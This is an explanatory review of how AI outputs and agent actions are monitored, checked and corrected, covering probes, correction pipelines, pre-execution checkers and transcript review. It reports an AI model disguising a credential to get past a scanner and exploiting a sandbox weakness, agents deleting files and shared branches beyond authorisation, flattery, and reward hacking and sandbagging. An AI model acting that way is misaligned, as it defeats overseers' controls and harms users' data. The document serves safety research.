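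### What the probe has learned

A probe learns whatever pattern in the activations separates the two sets of examples, and that pattern may have little to do with the fault. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. McKenzie and colleagues' probe made a similar mistake when a user mentioned collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe classified the message correctly.

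In De Negri and colleagues' study, the probes may partly have measured how long the response had run, because loops in Apertus and Llama usually started after a healthy response would have ended. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, recommends comparing every new probe with a classifier that reads only the text, on prompts whose words don't give away the answer. If the two do equally well, the probe may have learned nothing beyond vocabulary.

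Even an accurate probe does not show what caused a fault. A pattern of activity can accompany an invented name without causing it, as a fever accompanies an infection. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes, which is not part of training a probe. Obeso and colleagues cite experiments that did this and found patterns that both indicate whether a model recognises a name and affect whether it attempts an answer.

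### When the developer updates the model

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and kept the probes unchanged while updating the models in 12 ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those for refusals were the least.

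*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast. In one case, fine-tuning a model on 256 examples lowered the performance of ordinary probes by 8.1 points.

The signal usually survives fine-tuning but moves to a different pattern of activations. Retraining the probe restores most of the lost performance but requires labelled examples. Duan avoided the need for labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and learning how to convert one set of activations into the other. This repaired all 111 damaged probes Duan tested it on.

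Some updates may not need even that. Tsatsos applied unchanged probes from four base models to later versions of those models, including distilled ones (models trained to imitate another model), and judged the probes reusable based on their AUROC.

However, AUROC can also hide a failure here. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the share flagged after public model updates. In the worst of 18 tests, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every test where the share flagged had at least doubled or halved. An update that raises every score by the same amount keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In the worst case, a service with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would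 get about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100.

Converting the activations, as Duan recommends, often failed to bring the false-positive rate back to its target. Shire and Kim had more success with a simpler method. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that only 1% of those prompts reached. This method needs no new labels, but it corrects only the false-positive rate. To check whether the probe still detects enough harmful prompts, the operator needs examples that people have already labelled.

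### Closed models

Google can put probes into Gemini because it controls the model. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, sells this kind of access as a service. In February 2026 it announced that customers could use its platform to monitor models in production, including while they answer. The same month, Goodfire described modifying the software that runs Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, and collecting 3 billion activations overnight. A model's size is therefore not much of an obstacle when the operator has the weights, but none of this shows how many faults such a monitor catches.

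A hospital that rents a closed model could instead feed that model's answers to an open model and attach a probe to the open one. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models. A probe's AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text than on its own model's. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model lacked the knowledge to recognise correct statements. If that pattern continues, the method would be weakest for a hospital whose closed model is much more capable than the open one.

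It also loses much of the advantage of using a probe. The hospital has to pay to run a second model, as it would with a guard model, and the probe reads the second model's activations as that model processes the finished text. The probe can't detect signs of a fault that exist only in the closed model's activations.

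## Correcting an output after a fault is found

After a monitor flags a fault, an operator can respond in several ways. The table lists these responses from the least intrusive, leaving the output alone, to the most intrusive, changing the model.

| Response | What it needs from the monitor | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | A flag and an explanation | The user ignores a correct warning or follows a wrong one |
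| Withhold the output | A flag | The user never receives a sound answer |
| Regenerate the output | A flag, preferably with a reason | The new output repeats the error or adds another |
| Edit the output | The faulty passage and evidence of what is right | The edit damages correct text |
| Steer the model while it writes | A flag at the right moment | The model abandons sound reasoning |
| Retrain the model | Many reliable labels, usually with correct answers | The training changes answers that had no fault |

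A guard model's label or a probe's score is enough to withhold a discharge summary. Editing the summary requires a claim-by-claim checker, which locates the faulty passage and can provide the evidence it used.

Regenerating works best for errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A consistent error will probably return unless the new prompt supplies the missing evidence. Steering works only if the mistake is flagged before the model has built on it, but the probes for repetition loops often first flagged a loop after it had begun. Only those who control the model's weights can retrain it, and retraining can make probes that researchers fitted to the old version less accurate.

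### Generator, critic and corrector

Systems that edit text usually divide the work into three roles. A generator writes the answer, a critic looks for faults in it, and a corrector rewrites it using the critic's feedback. The feedback can be just "good" or "bad", or a list of false claims with evidence against each. The roles can be filled by three models or by one model with three prompts.

Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, describe a system with a detailed critic. It works in six steps:

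1. A language model splits the answer into single claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. The system searches Google for each claim and keeps the top three results, with up to 4,000 characters of text from each page.
3. A language model decides whether each passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and gives a probability. It also compares the passages with each other.
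4. A probabilistic model combines these judgements. Every claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a passage from a reliable source starts at 99%. A claim that ends above 50% counts as true and one below 50% as false. A claim still at exactly 50% counts as unverified.
5. The corrector receives the answer, the false and unverified claims, and every passage connected to a false claim. It then rewrites the answer.
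6. The critic scores the new version. The system keeps it only if a larger share of its claims is supported, and repeats the process until the score reaches a target or stops rising.

The researchers tested the system on 200 questions from VELI5, a dataset they built from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About half of the dataset's answers came from the forum, and a language model wrote the rest with deliberate errors. The researchers ran the whole system on each of four models in turn. The share of supported claims rose from 62–78% to 84–97%, an average gain of 21 percentage points.

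However, the models gained 17 points when they corrected the answers from memory, without a critic or search results. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar forum posts in training. The scores also come from the same critic that guides the corrections, so a false claim that the critic accepts counts as a success.

The results were less favourable when human reviewers checked 30 corrected answers, which had originally contained an average of 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. The system had fixed 67% of the false claims but lost 28% of the true ones. That is roughly 1.6 repairs and 1.2 losses per answer, although a lost claim may have been omitted rather than replaced by a false one.

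Another test used 100 true claims, so the right response was to change nothing. Each claim came with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. With the four larger models, an LLM judge found that the system's version was not equivalent to the original in 13% to 40% of cases. When the same models corrected the claims from memory, the figure was 63% to 83%. Some of those changes may have been harmless additions, but a model told to correct something will usually change it, even if it is already correct. The critic may be most useful for preventing these unnecessary changes.

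Earlier research had found that a small trained corrector can improve the output of a much larger generator. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter corrector on the corrections in VELI5. It achieved about 60% of the full system's average gain in precision with one model call per answer, whereas the full system needs a call for every pairing of a claim with a passage. The small corrector also improved biographies by ChatGPT and history answers by Llama 3.3 70B, but by less. A large generator therefore doesn't need an equally large corrector, although this one learned from the output of a system that uses much more computation.

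### Edit, delete or start again

Correcting individual claims cannot fix every wrong answer. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SERC*, describe a model's biography of the Brazilian ornithologist Fernando da Costa Novaes that presented him as a footballer. After claim-by-claim correction, the text called him both an ornithologist and a former attacking midfielder.

SERC first compares the subject of the answer with the subject of a web search. If they do not match, the model discards its answer and writes a new one from the search results. If they match, the model runs one search per sentence to check the claims in it. It corrects claims that the evidence contradicts and deletes those that the evidence does not mention.

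The model then rewrites each sentence from the remaining claims without seeing the original wording, which it might otherwise copy. It also updates claims that depend on a corrected one. When it changed a description of the athlete Josh Mansour from cricketer to rugby player, it also replaced the mention of his fast bowling with one of ball-carrying.

With Llama 3 8B, SERC raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 60% to 86%, while the average number of claims fell from 23.9 to 18.5. Multiplying these averages suggests that supported claims rose from about 14 to 16 and unsupported claims fell from about 10 to 3. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing false or doubtful material. With Qwen2.5 14B, supported claims rose from about 10 to 18, so SERC also added a lot of correct information.

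Deleting every claim that the evidence does not cover is reasonable for a biography, but it can be dangerous in a hospital. This would remove nifedipine from the discharge summary even if the record was just out of date. A claim with no evidence for or against it should go to a person who can check it.

### When correction does harm

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 10 of them are wrong. A corrector checks all 100, fixes 6 of the wrong ones and makes 7 of the right ones wrong. The number of right answers falls from 90 to 89, even though the corrector fixes 60% of the errors and ruins fewer than 8% of the right answers.

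In general, correction increases the number of right answers only if

w × r > (1 − w) × s

Here w is the share of answers that are wrong, r is the share of wrong answers that the corrector repairs, and s is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. In the example, w × r is 0.06 and (1 − w) × s is 0.07.

The same corrector would be useful with a worse generator. If 30 of the 100 answers were wrong, it would fix 18 of them and spoil about 5 right ones, raising the total of right answers from 70 to about 83. A corrector that helped one model may therefore harm a better one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found signs of this with answers to history questions, in which about 89% or more of the claims were already supported. Their system made almost no difference, and several rival methods made the answers worse.

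A monitor can reduce the damage a corrector does by choosing which answers it receives. The hospital monitor described earlier flagged 8 of 10 faulty summaries and 9 of 90 faultless ones. If the corrector worked only on those 17, it would repair about 5 and spoil about 1, leaving 94 of the 100 summaries correct. This assumes that the corrector handles flagged summaries as well as any others. That may be optimistic, because the sound summaries that the monitor wrongly flags could also be harder for the corrector to judge.

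These sums also treat all errors as equal. A hospital would not trade one spoiled dose for several repaired job titles.

### Whether correction needs a different model

SERC uses the same model as generator, critic and corrector, but it still needs outside evidence. When Kim and colleagues switched off the web search in a test on 20 biographies, correction slightly lowered the share of supported claims for both models tested.

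Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because the errors are their own. He gave a model a question and an answer with a planted error. In one version the error appeared in the user's message, and in the other it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. The wording was otherwise identical. The **self-correction blind spot** is

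1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%, though all 16 models are now old.

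Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction. The typical example contains 30 such words in one set of examples from reasoning models and 170 in another. Retraining a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

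A model can correct many errors in a user's message that it leaves in its own reply. This blind spot is a good reason to check an answer in a separate step, but not to use a different or narrower model, since the same model produced both results. The gap between judges and agents in *SafePro* supports the same conclusion.

Planted errors may be easier to correct than natural ones. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and failed to correct, as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so a separate check by the same model would have missed most of them. The model may not know enough to recognise the errors it misses, so finding them would take outside evidence or a model with different knowledge. That model could be a specialist or, equally, a more capable general-purpose model.

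### Inserting doubt while a model reasons

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) separates detecting an error from acting on a warning about it, both of which self-correction requires. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each faulty solution. The analysis covers 2,017 faulty solutions to problems that the same open model sometimes solved.

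The models' stated confidence was almost useless for detecting wrong steps. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated wrong steps from sound ones with an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561.

To test how the model responds to a warning, Theron cut faulty solutions just after the first wrong step, replaced the stated confidence and had the model continue. Some prompts also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if confidence was below 50%. In another condition, the text included an explicit statement that the step contained an error. These tests and a comparison on sound solutions produced 27,568 continuations. The table gives the percentage of faulty solutions that ended in the right answer.

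| Model | Confidence set to 95% | Confidence set to 10% | Set to 10%, with instruction to re-examine | Told that the step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 35.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 43.0 |

Theron concludes that the main bottleneck is detecting errors, not responding to doubt. The models respond even to a low number that doesn't indicate what went wrong. But repair is also a serious bottleneck, because at least 57% of continuations failed even when the text identified the faulty step. The Phi-4 figures are uncertain because they rest on only 25 faulty solutions.

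The study does not show that these models could never find their own errors. Theron did not ask them to check a finished solution in a separate step, and did not test larger models or models trained to reason at length.

False warnings did considerable damage. With the instruction to re-examine, setting Llama's confidence to 10% instead of 95% raised its success on faulty solutions from 16.6% to 32.5%, a gain of 15.9 points. On solutions that had been sound so far, it lowered success from 76.2% to 53.4%, a loss of 22.8 points. The monitor's warnings therefore help only if their precision is above

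loss on sound solutions / (gain on faulty solutions + loss on sound solutions)

For Llama this is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. It is 21% for Phi-4, 28% for Qwen and 81% for Mistral. A monitor with 47% precision, as in the earlier hospital example, would improve the results of Phi-4 and Qwen but worsen those of Llama and Mistral. Developers therefore have to test a monitor together with the model it will interrupt.

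### Redirecting an agent as it works

In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) tested a monitor that watches an agent's reasoning and tries to redirect it when it repeats itself, drifts off topic or gets stuck. The design allows the monitor to add guidance to the agent's context, alert a person or restate the task, but the experiments used only added guidance.

One version of the companion is the agent's own model, Gemma 4 E4B, with a separate prompt. After every second step, it reads the agent's last three steps, labels the agent's state and writes guidance if needed. The other version uses a probe on the agent's activations to decide when to intervene.

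In early sessions on the liar paradox (whether "this sentence is false" is true), the first version cut repetition between steps by 52% to 62% and took up about 11% of the running time. But in a broader test of six tasks, with three runs of each, the prompted version raised the quality score by an average of only 0.05 standard deviations and did not reduce repetition overall.

The probe version raised quality by an average of 0.47 standard deviations and added no measurable running time. Most of that average comes from the liar paradox task, where the gain was 2.04, and the average gain across the other five tasks was about 0.16. Neither version improved the result on three of the six tasks, and both made it worse on one of those three, a puzzle about whether a ship stays the same ship after someone replaces all its parts.

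Khan and Khan suggest using companions on open-ended tasks and avoiding them on structured ones. Their individual results fit this advice poorly, since the ship puzzle is open-ended and both versions helped with designing an algorithm, which is a structured task. Khan and Khan call the work a feasibility study, and with so few runs, much of the variation could be chance. Gemma also graded its own work, and the probe learned from the prompted companion's labels, with only three examples of degraded reasoning in the main experiment.

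The prompted companion intervened about once per task on average when tested on two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but neither model's quality score improved on any of the three tasks. Very small models may be unable to use the guidance. However, the score depended mainly on response length and completeness, so it could have missed an improvement in reasoning.

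## Checking an agent's actions before they run

An agent's actions may have permanent effects, so a monitor has to judge a command before it runs, usually while the agent waits. If an agent deletes a database table, rewording its report does not bring the data back. By contrast, when a model writes a faulty summary, a hospital can still withhold or rewrite it before anyone reads it.

A command alone may not show whether it is wrong. Deleting a table is routine if the agent has already copied the data but disastrous if the copy failed, and the evidence of the copy is several steps earlier. Whether the command is acceptable also depends on the user's instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which the company's coding agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. In one, the agent deleted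 shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and in another it tried to restructure a database in live use. An honest mistake or a malicious instruction hidden in a file could lead to the same command.

### From a proposed command to a decision

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up the old test data", and the agent proposes to delete a table called patients_old. Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, sells a monitor called Watcher for such cases, which it introduced in February 2026. According to Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*, a command from Claude Code can pass through five stages:

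1. **Tool settings.** The company can set a tool to always allow, always deny or always ask a person. If the database tool is on "always allow", the table disappears at once, because that setting also switches off any rule against deleting tables.
2. **Command rules.** Fixed patterns can allow the command, deny it, send it to a person or require a model to grade it.
3. **Triage.** A fast, cheap language model scores the command. A low score approves it, and any other score sends it to the next stage. Triage cannot deny anything.
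4. **Full review.** Another model scores the command from 1 to 10. The company chooses the score at which Watcher asks a person and the score at which it denies the command.
5. **A person.** The developer approves or refuses the command in the coding agent's own permission prompt.

If the company had set these limits at 5 and 8, a score of 6 would send the deletion to the developer, who may know whether anyone still uses the table.

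The full review is more thorough than triage, but it need not use a more specialised model. Apollo Research's *Watcher* gives Gemini Flash Lite as an example for triage and Claude Sonnet for the full review. Both are general-purpose models prompted to do a narrower job. A dangerous command that triage approves never reaches the better model, which is a weakness of any cascade.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that the product, which Apollo sells, catches 93% of high-severity failures, wrongly flags under 1% of harmless tool calls, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent.

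The company also has to decide what happens when the monitor breaks down. If grading fails or takes too long, Watcher sends the command to a person by default, though the company can choose to deny or allow it instead. If the Watcher program on the developer's machine stops responding, commands that need a grade wait briefly before Watcher denies them. In an unattended run, Watcher also denies commands that it would otherwise send to a person.

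Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This protects it from being persuaded by the agent that the patients_old table is unused, or from following malicious instructions in a file the agent has read. But the checker also loses useful evidence, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up the table's name or guessed it.

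Anthropic also tested giving the checker other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the results made the checker worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the commands, it caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### Fixed rules and general-purpose judges

Fixed rules are fast, need little compute and are easy to audit. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests how well such rules work on unfamiliar commands. The system starts with 170 hand-written rules and software that undoes common ways of disguising a command. A language model judges the actions that the rules leave undecided. Each action gets one of four verdicts: allow, warn, send for review or block.

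The unfamiliar test had 189 actions, about half of them attacks that depend on intent more than wording. A second person labelled the actions without seeing the original labels and largely agreed with them. In the table, a harmless action counts as flagged if it received any verdict except "allow", and a dangerous action counts as missed if it received "allow" or "warn".

| Checker | Exact verdict correct | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
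|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| The same rules plus an extra set | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

No checker blocked a harmless action outright, so every false alarm was a warning or a request for review. A request for review still stops the agent until somebody answers it.

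The table does not support Yang's conclusion that a more capable judge raises fewer false alarms but does not miss fewer attacks. Neither Haiku nor Sonnet flagged any harmless actions, but Haiku missed five times as many dangerous ones as Sonnet did. The percentages fit a test with 87 dangerous actions, of which Haiku would have missed ten, Opus four, Sonnet two and GPT-5.5 one. With differences of only a few actions, the test is too small to rank the three strongest judges.

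Yang also argues that adding more rules cannot separate actions that differ only in intent. Accuracy on database actions stayed at 29% with the extra rules, while Opus reached 86%. But those rules covered cloud services and automated software deployment, so they were unlikely to help with databases. They did improve accuracy in two of the five categories that Yang classes as dependent on intent, from 52% to 65% on network actions and from 36% to 48% on deployment actions.

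The logical argument is stronger than the experiment. An agent can use the same command to read a stored password whether it is fixing a fault or stealing the password, so neither a rule nor a language model can distinguish the two cases from the command alone. The judge needs other evidence, such as the user's request or where the data will go next.

Rules did much better on a familiar set of 630 actions, which their developers had already used to revise them. They gave the exact verdict 95.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the best judge. Accuracy was highest, at 98.3%, when Sonnet could make the rules' verdict stricter if it was confident enough. This also cut missed dangerous actions from 6.1% to 0.9% without adding false alarms. On the unfamiliar set, the same arrangement reached only about 78% accuracy, because the judge could not overturn the rules' false alarms.

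AgentTrust also learns from its judge's decisions. When a danger has recognisable wording, the system writes a new rule, so later cases do not need the judge. Other cases go into a memory of past decisions. Reusing the verdict from the most similar past case was right only about 58% of the time, because harmless and harmful commands often look alike. On 98 cases that depend on intent, letting the judge read similar past cases raised accuracy from 70% to 84% when two judges had agreed on each stored verdict, but only to 72% when the memory held one judge's unchecked verdicts.

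A small trained classifier could be a cheaper alternative to a general-purpose judge, but Yang did not test one. Mo and colleagues trained a small specialist model that did very well on agent safety, but they tested it on records from the same sources as its training data. Labelled examples of real faults are scarce here too, and Anthropic had collected only 52 overeager actions for its own test.

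### Automatic approval at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic built its checker, auto mode, because Claude Code users were approving 93% of permission requests and often stopped reading them carefully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers "block", the same model rereads the case and reasons at length before deciding. File reads and edits inside the project skip both steps.

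The quick answer wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. The longer review reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true share after the longer review could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to tidy up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the shared history. A checker with the same weakness could treat "clean up the old test data" as permission to delete patients_old.

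A blocked agent can try again. Claude Code returns the reason for the block with an instruction to find a safer approach, then stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent made three different attempts at the same harmful result, and the checker independently missed 17% of such attempts, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The limit on blocks therefore matters as well as the detection rate. Watcher is stricter and, after two blocks in a row, sends the next one to a person.

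People may be worse than the checker at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and an engineer responsible for a hospital database might read requests more carefully.

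The checker also missed some attacks designed to fool it. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve auto mode. The checker then missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%, counting both those Anthropic had seen and those Apollo had held back. Anthropic reports in the same announcement that no prompt-injection attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the checker works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

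OpenAI uses a **sandbox**, an isolated environment, to limit which files its coding agent, Codex, can change and whether it can use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Codex agent that reviews requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

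The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions when the test covered three categories of attack, but 90.2% when it covered all categories. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the extra misses were not serious. Anthropic tested its checker on real overeager actions and OpenAI used invented ones, so their results do not show which checker is better.

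Both companies use general-purpose models for a narrow task. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising danger and the user's intentions, which fits the improvement from Haiku to Sonnet in Yang's test. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and warn that it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

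### Harm spread over several steps

A model can pursue a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. When a scanner blocked a command that contained a login credential, the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer detected it. The model wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner.

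After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and says the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, but it gives no detection rate. It judged all the missed actions low severity. One was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

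Some agents delegate work to other agents, which can hide where an instruction came from. If a coding agent tells a second agent to delete patients_old, a checker that reads only the second agent's session may mistake that instruction for the user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the task when one agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results.

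Watcher checks for patterns across several steps only in a later review, which cannot stop the agent. This more thorough security review runs after an hour of inactivity if any command in the session scored at least 7 in the full review. A series of commands that all scored 6 would not trigger the security review, although a user can request it.

Checking everything afterwards also produces many alerts. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records after an earlier search had missed an incident in which a model under test gained internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for a second review by Claude, which found the four incidents the company already knew about.

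### What permissions can do without judgement

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, and several security engineers would put conventional controls first, including isolation, network logs, and credentials that give an agent only the access its task requires. If an agent's database login does not permit deleting tables, the agent cannot get around that limit by persuasion. A network log does not prevent a leak, but it records every connection, including any the agent omits from its own report.

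In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project would have prevented the deletion even if nothing had detected the mistake. An automatic reviewer might also have caught it, but these cases do not show whether it would.

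OpenAI's design largely follows this order. Its *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer replaces the person who approves requests, but does not give the agent more folders to change or turn on network access. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the sandbox left the reviewer only 7% of actions to judge.

But fixed controls have drawbacks. Anthropic says that a sandbox needs new settings for each new capability, and that tasks that need network access break its isolation. Users also weaken controls that get in their way. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let an agent run almost any program. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the checker can still review the commands.

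A sandbox can also have faults. The long-running OpenAI model was told to post some results only to the company's internal chat, but its test instructions called for a public post. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

| A fixed control can enforce | This still needs judgement |
|---|---|
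| The agent's login cannot delete tables in the live database | Whether the user's request covers a table that the agent does have permission to delete |
| The agent can change files only in one folder | Whether the user would want a particular change in that folder |
| The agent can connect only to approved addresses | Whether the data it sends to an approved address is confidential |
| The agent must stop after three denials | Whether a series of permitted steps leads to something the user would refuse |

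Apollo Research notes that the same command can be dangerous on a live system and normal in a test environment, so it lets security teams set firm boundaries and engineers adjust the rest. Anthropic gives its judge context, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. It also has a "hard deny" category for sending secrets outside the company, which users cannot override in auto mode. But a model still has to recognise that an action belongs in that category, so this is less certain to stop a leak than blocking the connection.

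For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. Fixed controls could improve that review by reducing the number of requests, since the testers paid less attention as requests accumulated. Fewer requests would not be enough, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A request to delete patients_old should therefore show the developer what the table contains, which programs use it and whether a working backup exists.

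## Reviewing records to find out what went wrong

A monitor can detect a fault without showing why it occurred. Suppose the coding agent deleted the table patients_old while a program still needed it. The command log shows that the agent deleted the table, but not whether it misread the request, obeyed an instruction hidden in a file or never received the message that the backup had failed. Each cause needs a different fix, and a rule against deleting tables would not address any of them.

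*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an ambiguous request or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts. The three are often linked, with system and contextual factors leading to a cognitive error. The table applies this scheme to the deletion.

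| Possible cause | Kind | Record that would help | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connecting software cut off the backup program's error message | System | The program's full output, and the part that reached the model | Rerun with the whole message |
| A file contained an instruction to delete the table | Contextual | Every file the agent read | Rerun without that instruction |
| The agent assumed that any table with "old" in its name was unused | Cognitive | The request and the agent's written reasoning | Rerun with a different table name |

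Nobody can run these tests unless the operator has kept the records. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. Even a developer with all the records may be unsure of the cause. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

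### The steps of a review

An AI-assisted review usually includes most of these steps:

1. **Collect** the transcripts, which record what the agent read, wrote and did.
2. **Search** them for suspicious words or results.
3. **Label** each transcript, usually by having a language model score it for a particular fault.
4. **Cluster** the faulty cases, so that similar ones can be compared.
5. **Form a hypothesis** about what the cases in a cluster have in common.
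6. **Rerun the model** with the suspected cause removed, and see whether the fault disappears.
7. **Have people check a sample**, including some transcripts that the reviewing model passed.

Labelling detects faults and clustering can suggest a cause, but the rerun provides the strongest evidence of the cause. People can check samples at any stage, and an early check can stop a labelling error from affecting later stages.

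### How well models label transcripts

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had been using language models to look for misbehaviour in its own tests, but it had no correct labels to check their findings against. In October 2025 it released MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from software and research tasks. MALT concentrates on **reward hacking**, in which an agent gets a good score by getting around the rules of the task, and **sandbagging**, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

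METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and using automated classifiers. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. Another model then removed any mention of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. METR tested its monitors only on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed, because it estimates that about 6% of the other labels are wrong.

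The monitors were general-purpose models with a simple prompt. They read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated for context, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is about as many false alarms as METR's staff could check during an evaluation.

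Hiding the agent's written reasoning from monitors had little effect on how well they detected reward hacking, but made them worse at detecting sandbagging. An agent that cheats usually has to do so in its code, where a monitor can see it. An agent that fails on purpose may write the same code as one that can't do the task, so the only evidence may be in its reasoning. The reward hacking result is less certain because few of those transcripts included any reasoning.

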